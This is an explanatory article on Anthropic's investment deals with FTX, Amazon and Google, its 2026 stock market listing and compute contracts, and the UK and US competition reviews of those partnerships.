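# Anthropic's investment deals with FTX, Amazon and Google, and the dispute over its dependence on them

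## Who funded Anthropic up to early 2025, and what did they get?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models and calls itself a safety and research company. Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings and both former vice presidents at OpenAI, founded it with several colleagues in early 2021. Much of its early money came first from the cryptocurrency group FTX and then from Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell access to its models and develop competing models. Critics argue that these ties commit a company with a safety mission to a commercial race. Others reply that the investors own a good deal of Anthropic but have little say in how it is run.

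Anthropic needs outside money to pay for compute, the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run AI models. To train a model like Claude, a company repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers using a very large body of text, on thousands of specialised chips that work in parallel for weeks or months. Once the model is on sale, answering each user's question takes more chip time. Few firms own data centres on this scale. The main ones are Amazon (through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft and Google, which are cloud providers, meaning they rent out compute over the internet. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, a Series A of $124 million, it already planned to spend the money on computationally intensive research.

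Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors have a good deal of room in how they balance the two, and the company can still take investors and make profits.

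Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that earns nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in 2024 that the number of these directors would grow, according to the regulator's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Under the 2026 filing, they make up a majority of the board. Investors cannot buy those seats, because ordinary shares carry no vote on them. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

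### FTX's stake and its resale

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had also founded its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. Anthropic announced a $580 million Series B round on 29 April 2022, SiliconANGLE reported in *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). It had about 40 employees at the time. Anthropic said Bankman-Fried led the round and that the other investors included Caroline Ellison of Alameda, Nishad Singh of FTX, Jim McClave, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The money was for "large-scale experimental infrastructure", which for an AI company mostly means computing power.

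FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The deal is better dated to April 2022 than to 2021, the year given in several reports, including Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. According to Anthropic's announcements, its 2021 round raised $124 million in total, so $500 million fits only into the Series B, where it would leave about $80 million for all other investors. Some of the cash may have moved before the Series B was announced, which would explain the earlier date.

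The usual figure for FTX's stake, about 8%, describes its holding in March 2024. FTX probably started with a larger percentage, which shrank as Anthropic issued new shares to others. If $500 million had bought 8% in 2022, the deal would have valued Anthropic at $6.25 billion, but Fortune (2023) put its valuation at nearly $5 billion a year later, in May 2023. CNBC reported during the resale in March 2024 that the stake consisted of class B shares, which carried no voting rights.

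FTX and Alameda collapsed in November 2022 (Kharif 2024, *Former Alameda co-CEO Sam Trabucco forfeits yacht, apartments to FTX creditors*), less than seven months after the Series B announcement. The shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, whose managers had to raise cash for FTX's customers. In early 2024, the managers asked the court for permission to sell the stake in portions at times of their choosing, and the judge agreed (Blockworks, *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*).

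The first sale appeared in a filing of 22 March 2024. The estate agreed to sell shares for $884 million to about two dozen buyers, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). The largest buyer, according to Blockworks, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investor. It bought about 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity bought almost 1.5 million shares for just over $44 million.

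Fidelity's figures work out to about $30 a share. By early June 2024 the estate had sold its last 15 million shares, also at $30 each, for more than $452 million, Bitcoinist reported. The venture capital firm G Squared bought the most, 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. At $30 a share, the March agreement must have covered about 29.5 million shares, or two-thirds of the estate's total holding.

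Press reports during the sale said that Saudi buyers were barred. None of the named buyers is Saudi, which is consistent with those reports but doesn't prove them. Any such bar did not cover all Gulf state money, since a fund with ties to the Abu Dhabi government bought the largest lot.

In all, the estate received about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times the $500 million FTX had paid about two years earlier, for a profit of roughly $836 million. A post on Binance gives $1.3 billion as FTX's "total gain", but that figure doesn't subtract what FTX paid. The sale price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. Less than a year later, in March 2025, it was worth $61.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*), so the estate sold before most of the rise.

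The FTX episode left Anthropic with few obligations. FTX had paid cash for shares. It had no data centres to rent out and no cloud customers to sell Claude to, and its stake ended up with a few dozen financial investors. The Amazon and Google investments came with considerably more obligations.

### Amazon's $8 billion

On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and take a minority position. It paid $1.25 billion that month and the other $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

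Both payments took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Conversion typically happens when the company next sells shares to other investors, at a price that depends on that sale. If a lender puts in $1 billion and the note converts when the company is worth $20 billion, including the new money, the lender gets 5%. If the company is worth $40 billion by then, the same loan buys only 2.5%, so many notes give the lender a discount or set a maximum conversion price. Convertible notes suit a young company whose value is changing fast, because the two sides do not have to agree on a valuation when the money arrives. Amazon and Anthropic did not give a valuation in September 2023, and the conversion terms remain confidential, but the regulator did publish that Amazon's notes convert into non-voting equity.

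In return Anthropic made a set of promises about where it would do its computing and where it would sell:

- AWS became its "primary cloud provider" for critical work, including safety research and the development of future models, and Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads there.
- Anthropic would build, train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, chips that Amazon designs itself as an alternative to Nvidia's, and would help Amazon develop later versions of them.
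- It made a long-term commitment to offer future models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which business customers reach models from several developers. AWS customers would get early access to some features for customising Claude.
- Amazon's own engineers could build Claude into Amazon products.

The announcement is loosely worded. Anthropic "plans" to run most of its work on AWS, and the announcement doesn't specify what share of training must take place on Trainium. The Competition and Markets Authority describes the supply of compute, the sales through Bedrock and the licence for Amazon's own products as non-exclusive, so Anthropic remained free to deal with Amazon's rivals. It was already working with Google, which it had named its "preferred" cloud provider earlier in 2023. Meyer (2023), in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*, noted with some amusement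 how soon Anthropic had added a "primary" one.

Amazon also obtained rights that the September announcement did not mention. It could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and raise concerns about them, but it did not get a vote. The Competition and Markets Authority learned of these rights in April 2024 from Amazon's answers to its questions. The published text redacts which issues they cover, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the rights are.

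In November 2024 Amazon promised another $4 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion, and Anthropic said that Amazon would remain a minority investor. AWS also became Anthropic's primary training partner. Anthropic's staff were writing kernels, the low-level programs that directly control a chip's calculations, for Amazon's Trainium chips and contributing to Neuron, the software that AWS supplies with them. They worked closely with the chip designers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's semiconductor unit. Amazon also secured a period of exclusivity after each new Claude model came out, during which only AWS customers would be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data.

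Amazon paid the second $4 billion in instalments, which the usual "$8 billion by 2024" doesn't show. According to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Amazon's quarterly report, Amazon bought $1.3 billion of Anthropic's notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to buy $1.4 billion more in the fourth. If both purchases were part of the $4 billion promised in November 2024, as seems likely, Anthropic had received at most $1.3 billion of that promise by early 2025, and Amazon had paid about $5.3 billion of the $8 billion.

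### Google's money, paid and promised

Google invested before Amazon. In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, it signed a side letter, a private agreement that supplements the main investment contract. Late that year it paid $300 million for an estimated 10% of Anthropic, though this became public only in early 2023, together with the cloud partnership. Since the side letter came before the collapse, Google did not step in afterward to replace FTX.

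Google's later investments are harder to total because press reports often add what it had paid to what it had only agreed to pay. In May 2023 Google took part in Anthropic's $450 million Series C, led by the venture firm Spark Capital, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023) by Orrick, Anthropic's law firm. Google's portion is not public. In October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had paid $550 million and had newly agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists Google's investment as $2.55 billion. That is the sum of those two amounts, so most of it is a ceiling on future payments.

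Better figures emerged in March 2025, when the *New York Times* obtained filings with details of Anthropic's ownership that the company had to submit in an antitrust case against Google. According to the passage that Gruber (2026) quotes from, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and was contractually limited to 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Google was due to lend Anthropic another $750 million in September 2025 through a convertible note that the two companies had agreed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics interpreted the same filings as showing that Google had already invested more than $3 billion, not including the $750 million.

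This is hard to reconcile with the earlier total. If the $750 million was the last part of the $2 billion promise, Google can have paid no more than $1.8 billion of the $2.55 billion by March 2025, and over $1.2 billion must then have come under other agreements. That is possible, since the Competition and Markets Authority's text of late 2024 refers to further terms that Google and Anthropic had agreed about Google's shares, though the details are redacted. Until one of the companies publishes a full schedule, the best available figure is "more than $3 billion paid by March 2025", which comes from a press account of the filings.

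At the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, $750 million would have bought about 1.2% of Anthropic, raising Google's stake from 14% to about 15.2%, just over its 15% limit. Whether Google actually exceeded the limit depended on the conversion terms and on how many new shares Anthropic sold to others in the meantime.

Google's commercial terms resembled Amazon's. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, Google held non-voting shares and notes that convert into more of them, supplied Anthropic with compute that included its own TPU chips, and distributed Claude through Vertex AI, its counterpart to Amazon's Bedrock. None of these arrangements was exclusive. Anthropic had committed to buying a certain amount of compute from Google, but the published text omits the figure. Google also had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management, a right other investors held in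 the same or a similar form.

Federal Trade Commission staff studied Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, along with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. They found that such deals required the AI developer to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which they called "circular spending". Their summary does not give the portion for each company, and they caution that not every term applies to every deal. Still, the announced investment totals overstate how much Anthropic could spend freely, even if compute was what it most needed to buy.

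Both companies promised far more in 2026. Anthropic projected in its filing that after its stock market listing, Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7%, still generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The table below covers only the deals up to early 2025.

| Date | Investor | Sum | Instrument | Rights and promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
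| April 2022 | FTX group | About $500 million | Shares | No votes, according to CNBC; estate resold the stake in 2024 for about $1.34 billion |
| Late 2022 | Google | $300 million | Non-voting shares | Estimated 10% stake; consultation rights; "preferred" cloud provider from early 2023 |
| By October 2023 | Google | $550 million in total, including the $300 million | Split not public | As above |
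| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion promised | Partly convertible notes, apparently including $750 million due in September 2025 | No votes, board seat or observer; stake limited to 15% |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Convertible note into non-voting equity | Consultation rights; AWS as primary cloud provider; use of Trainium; future models on Bedrock |
| March 2024 | Amazon | $2.75 billion | Convertible note into non-voting equity | As above |
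| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion promised, paid in instalments | Convertible notes | AWS as primary training partner; early fine-tuning for AWS customers |

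## What ties Anthropic to Amazon and Google today?

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amazon and Google made larger offers in April 2026. Amazon paid $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Google paid $10 billion and, as Nolan reported, promised another $30 billion if milestones are met.

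Google's money depends mainly on Anthropic's sales, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic can ask for it until December 2030 if its revenue over the previous twelve months has reached agreed targets and it meets conditions in some of its compute agreements with third parties. Google may defer the payments that depend on revenue, though Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far. Amazon provides its money in steps of $5 billion, each time Anthropic reaches a compute capacity milestone under their contracts (Zinner, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that the revenue targets and capacity figures are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

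Some of the conditional money seems to have arrived already. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, as Lichtenberg reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Subtracting the $8 billion it promised in 2023 and 2024 and the $5 billion of April 2026 leaves about $5 billion, which could be one conditional payment. That would fit Zinner's finding that $15 billion was still on offer. Google had invested about $23 billion before the stock market listing, and its remaining offer was up to $20 billion, so it too had probably paid part of the conditional sum. Google also bought shares alongside the listing, which reduces that remaining offer by up to $10 billion.

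Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO) sold shares at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on 19 November. When the sale closed a day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion before fees. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven rent out compute or make chips and other parts for it. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

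### Ownership and votes

After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus. At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. The banks running the IPO also used an option to buy 147 million extra shares, which probably diluted both stakes a little.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are all Class N stock. Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but they carry no vote except where the law requires one. If Amazon or Google sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become Class A shares with one vote each.

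Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they own, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share earns nothing but carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly all shareholder decisions, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. It lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

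The Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps its power to choose a majority of the directors through a single Class T share with no end date. Holders of the Class F share and of the public's Class A shares elect the rest. The trust generally has no vote on other shareholder business. Neither Amazon nor Google has a part in these votes.

Amazon could own much more of Anthropic, because it has converted only some of the convertible notes it bought under its 2023 and 2024 deals. The notes turn into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, and those with a face value of $6.2 billion remain. By Lichtenberg's figures, converting them all would raise Amazon's holding from 1.94 billion shares to about 3.48 billion, or 23.6% of the company. The extra 1.54 billion shares would cost Amazon about $4 each in cancelled debt and were worth about $128 billion at the IPO price. Amazon could instead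 ask for repayment when the notes fall due, in cash or by deducting the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts, but it would have little reason to do so at anything near the present share price.

Some of Amazon's notes did not convert because the contract allows conversion only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived that limit and chose not to. Its current holding of 14.6% is above the cap, probably because the two percentages use different totals. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion shares now in issue. Valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, implies about 18 billion shares, which presumably include shares Anthropic has yet to issue to employees and noteholders. Amazon holds 10.7% of that larger total, which is below the cap. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own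 cap, so the caps give Anthropic little protection from a larger Amazon or Google stake, and less than the investors' lack of votes does.

The notes also distort Anthropic's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic records them as a debt at their current market value, which was $130.5 billion at the end of September, so each rise in its own share price appears as a loss. These non-cash losses came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors also points out that the prospectus sections on principal shareholders and related parties cover only holders of voting stock, so they leave out Amazon and Google even though the two companies together own 28% of Anthropic.

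### Compute Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic has committed to spending a minimum amount with each of the three big cloud providers, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The table below combines Zinner's account of the October filing with the amended figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

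| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As with Google and Amazon; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
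| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for additional TPU chips | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments vary with delivery, price and how the chips are deployed |

Anthropic says it currently pays significantly more for compute under short-term contracts than under its multi-year ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic blamed the loss on $5 billion of short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for its donation matching programme. A company can save money by committing early to chips it expects to need anyway, but it loses money if it turns out to need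 fewer.

Spread evenly over the term of each contract, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon, or $27.5 billion together. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. The two minimums would take about 41% of that, or 81% if revenue halved. Such a fall is possible in principle because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

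These averages don't show when payments are due. Contracts like these often start small and grow as the provider builds more data centres, so the bill may be below $27.5 billion in the early years and well above it later. Sean gives one dated figure, $69.8 billion due to all suppliers together in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

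Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments count different things. The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion. The amended filing gives $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of September or soon afterwards, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Two earlier totals, "more than $750 billion" from Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, and "roughly $800b" from Mowshowitz, date from the first version of the filing. Anthropic left the overall total blank in that version, so both are presumably sums of the individual deals. Such sums can mix firm minimums with contracts that Anthropic may cancel and with estimates of future deliveries. The last row of the table, for additional TPU chips, is one such estimate, and Anthropic leaves it out of its own table of obligations.

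### How the money circulates

Amazon's deal with Anthropic is a simple case of circular financing, in which an investor's money returns to it as payment for its own products. Amazon pays Anthropic cash for shares or notes. Anthropic has separately promised to rent compute from Amazon, and pays for it partly with that cash. Amazon counts those payments as cloud revenue and still owns the shares. If Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon can also report a gain on the shares. Such gains on Amazon's private holdings came to $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg.

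The worry is that such sales look like demand from an independent customer, even though the seller has supplied some of the money. Amazon and Google have invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic, including Google's purchase at the IPO, and Anthropic owes them at least $231.3 billion over the life of the two contracts. Their investments could therefore cover at most 22% of the minimum payments. Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders and other shareholders over the coming decade.

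Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which supplies TPU capacity together with Google, is more fully circular. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee each quarter. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic to cover those fees, in effect lending it the rent, and the contract rules out paying any of this money in cash. According to Rijo, the interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter. By contrast, Anthropic can spend Amazon's and Google's cash on salaries or on another company's chips, as long as it also meets its minimums.

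### Selling Claude through the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, where customers can add it to their existing cloud bill. The provider collects the payment, keeps a fee and sends the rest to Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, the marketplaces accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

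The marketplaces' share of revenue may be falling, though one quarter is thin evidence of a trend. It was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and the nine-month figure of 44% implies a share of only about 40% in the third quarter. In dollars, marketplace sales were still growing fast. They were about $6.8 billion in the third quarter, compared with $7.8 billion in the entire first half, or about $3.9 billion a quarter.

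The fees averaged about 16 cents per marketplace dollar in 2025 and may have risen since. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase alone equals 35 cents per dollar of the $7.8 billion in marketplace sales. The two fee figures may not cover the same payments, so the comparison is loose. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the provider's fee as a sales cost. Its headline revenue therefore includes money that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep.

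Selling through cloud providers makes Claude easier for large companies to buy, because they have often approved a provider already and don't have to set up a new supplier. In exchange, Anthropic pays a fee and lets another company handle the billing. If one of the marketplaces began to favour a competing model, Anthropic would have to persuade those customers to buy directly from Anthropic.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

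Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three big cloud providers own part of it, buy Claude and sell it on to others, all while competing with it. The company says the resulting conflicts of interest are difficult to reduce or fully foresee.

Anthropic warns that the cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. The providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their marketplaces. Google, for example, can see what its cloud customers pay for Claude while it decides what to charge them for Gemini.

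Other warnings concern supply. When chips are scarce, a cloud provider may put its own needs first, or those of other customers, including competitors of Anthropic that it has invested in. Microsoft, for instance, has also invested in OpenAI. The contracts protect Anthropic only partially, because it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver without paying for it, but would still be short of chips.

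Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over one they leave out. The warnings are good evidence that Amazon and Google have the opportunity and the motive to use their position against Anthropic, but not that either has done so.

### What loosens the ties

Anthropic now has more suppliers than it did in 2024. When it announced a $65 billion funding round in May 2026, it listed new agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with Google and Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to two large data centres. It still called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner", although its minimum commitment to Google is now larger and runs for fewer years. All three big cloud providers also sell Claude, so a customer who leaves one can keep using Claude through another.

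Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The IPO and the private sale to suppliers added $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of about $249 billion. That is more than the entire minimum it owes Amazon and Google over the next decade, but much less than the $895.4 billion it has committed to all its suppliers.

Amazon and Google matter less as sources of capital than they once did. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised before the IPO, about $41 billion (29%) of it from the two companies. With the IPO and the private sale included, their share falls to about a fifth. As a listed company, Anthropic can also raise money by selling more shares to the public without asking either of them.

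The compute contracts are harder to loosen. New suppliers give Anthropic alternatives if Amazon or Google lets it down, but it must still pay both companies their minimums, and most of the new contracts are also long. The main exception is the SpaceXAI deal. At full delivery it would cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than the Google and Amazon minimums combined if those are spread evenly over time. From early 2027 either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so this capacity is also the easiest for Anthropic to lose.

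## What did the UK and US competition authorities conclude?

UK and US authorities examined Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024 and 2025, and none ordered the companies to change anything. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided it had no power to review either partnership as a merger. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of the contracts without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but later withdrew the request.

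### The UK test

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. The Competition and Markets Authority describes three conditions:

- Two businesses must "cease to be distinct", which means coming under common ownership or control.
- The UK turnover of the business being bought must exceed a threshold, £70 million in 2024, or the two businesses together must supply at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK.
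- If the deal has already gone through, the CMA must refer it for an in-depth investigation within four months of the deal or of being told the material facts, whichever is later.

An investor can have control in this sense without owning a majority. The lowest level that counts is material influence, the ability to significantly affect how a company runs its business, including its strategy and commercial aims. This influence usually comes from votes and board seats, but a supply contract or a loan can be enough. For example, a lender might have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company followed a particular policy. The CMA considers all of these together and looks at how the relationship works in practice, so an investor with only non-voting shares can still have material influence.

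The CMA assesses whether a deal harms competition only after it has established that there is a relevant merger situation. It never got as far as assessing harm for Amazon or Google, so it did not conclude that the partnerships were harmless. Its staff had opened each case because they saw a reasonable chance that the deal was a merger and would substantially lessen competition, but that is only the standard for starting an investigation.

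### Amazon: too small to review

The CMA announced its Amazon decision on 27 September 2024. Anthropic's UK turnover had not exceeded £70 million in its last financial year. The CMA also used information from the two companies and others to try several ways of defining and measuring what Amazon and Anthropic both supply, but none gave them a combined share of 25%. Because the deal failed the size condition, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

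It did list the rights that came with Amazon's investment. Amazon had the right to consult with management, raise concerns, and receive first notice of any potential change of control over Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer.

Amazon's right to first notice gives it a chance to bid if another company tries to take over Anthropic, but no veto. The Competition and Markets Authority disclosed this right in its summary but appears to have blacked it out in the full decision.

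Amazon maintained throughout that it had no material influence over Anthropic, and the CMA neither accepted nor rejected this. The CMA wrote that a compute or distribution contract can create material influence if it makes an AI developer dependent on the cloud provider, and that consultation rights can contribute to that influence.

### Google: no material influence

The CMA learned of Google's rights on 18 April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. It asked for comments on the Google partnership in July and opened a formal inquiry on 24 October, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). This time it ruled on material influence, announcing on 19 November that Google had none. Anthropic's UK turnover was again too low to meet the turnover test. The CMA left open whether the two companies met the 25% test, although it noted that they offered two of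 the world's leading AI models.

Google had no votes or board seat, and Anthropic told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that, as far as it knew, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked at Google. The CMA accepted that Google's consultation rights could in principle give it influence, but other investors also had such rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in its commercial decisions.

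The CMA also considered whether Google might sway Anthropic or its other shareholders through its standing in the industry. It thought this unlikely because Amazon had comparable expertise, and most other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge.

As for supply, Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts so that it would not depend on one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, customers could buy Claude through Amazon or directly from Anthropic, and other investors continued to put in money. None of Google's contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a course of action. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two companies, but most of it was technical and concerned how to run their compute and distribution agreements.

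The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic welcomed the decision and described itself as an independent company. The finding is fairly strong evidence about Google's position in November 2024, because the CMA read internal documents as well as contracts. It is weaker evidence about Amazon, because one of the CMA's reasons was that Anthropic had a primary cloud provider other than Google, namely Amazon.

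### Would the deals qualify today?

On 1 January 2025, the UK raised its turnover threshold to £100 million, according to Blake Morgan, a law firm. It kept the 25% test, but at least one of the businesses must now have UK turnover above £10 million. It also added a "hybrid" test, which a deal meets if one business has a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has a sufficient connection to the UK. Sidley's *Antitrust/Competition Update* (2025) explains that the two businesses do not have to overlap in what they do under this test. A&O Shearman notes that none of these changes apply to deals completed before 2025.

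Anthropic would almost certainly pass the turnover test at its present size. The £100 million threshold is about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in November 2024. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so UK customers would need to account for only 0.2% of it. The CMA looks at the last financial year, when sales were lower, so the question may not be formally settled until the 2026 accounts are available. Google could probably also qualify under the hybrid test because of its share of internet search.

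If a new Amazon investment came before the CMA now, the CMA could probably no longer close the case on the basis of Anthropic's size alone and would have to decide whether Amazon has material influence. The four-month limit would rule out most of the older investments, but Google's purchase of shares alongside the stock market listing in November 2026 is still recent enough to review.

The government may narrow the test for material influence. By mid-2026 it was considering a closed list of factors, according to Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026). These include board representation and a shareholding or voting threshold of, for example, 15%, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*. Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% are just below that figure, but Amazon would easily exceed it if it converted its remaining notes. Both companies might still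 face review with stakes below the threshold. According to an article on Mondaq, the list would also cover commercial and financial arrangements, and the CMA could still have opened its AI partnership inquiries under the proposed rules.

### The US study of the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study even if it suspects no violation. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency wanted to know whether the partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*).

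The Federal Trade Commission staff report of 17 January 2025 covers Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. To protect business secrets, staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership or "multiple" partnerships contained a term. Two of the three partnerships are Anthropic's, so a term in "multiple" partnerships must be in at least one of Anthropic's, but a term in "at least one" could be only in OpenAI's. The table shows what staff attributed to each developer by name, partly from public sources.

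| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares | Microsoft has a right to profits, with a reported cap of $92 billion |
| Influence | No specific right named | Microsoft had an observer on the board until 2024; one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years |
| Exclusivity | No specific term named | Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone |
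| Cloud spending | At least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google | "Billions" with Microsoft |
| Chips | Work with Amazon on Trainium | Work with Microsoft on its chips |

The spending commitments were large compared with the investments. Anthropic reportedly had to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years from September 2023, as much as Amazon's entire first investment. Its reported $3 billion commitment to Google was more than the $2.55 billion that staff listed as Google's investment. One cloud provider had said publicly that its investment and cloud contract were separate deals, but staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

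According to press reports, all three partnerships gave the cloud provider part of the developer's revenue, including some from the developer's direct sales. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in multiple partnerships, so at least one of Anthropic's partnerships included it. Multiple partnerships also limited how freely the developer could share benefits with other cloud providers.

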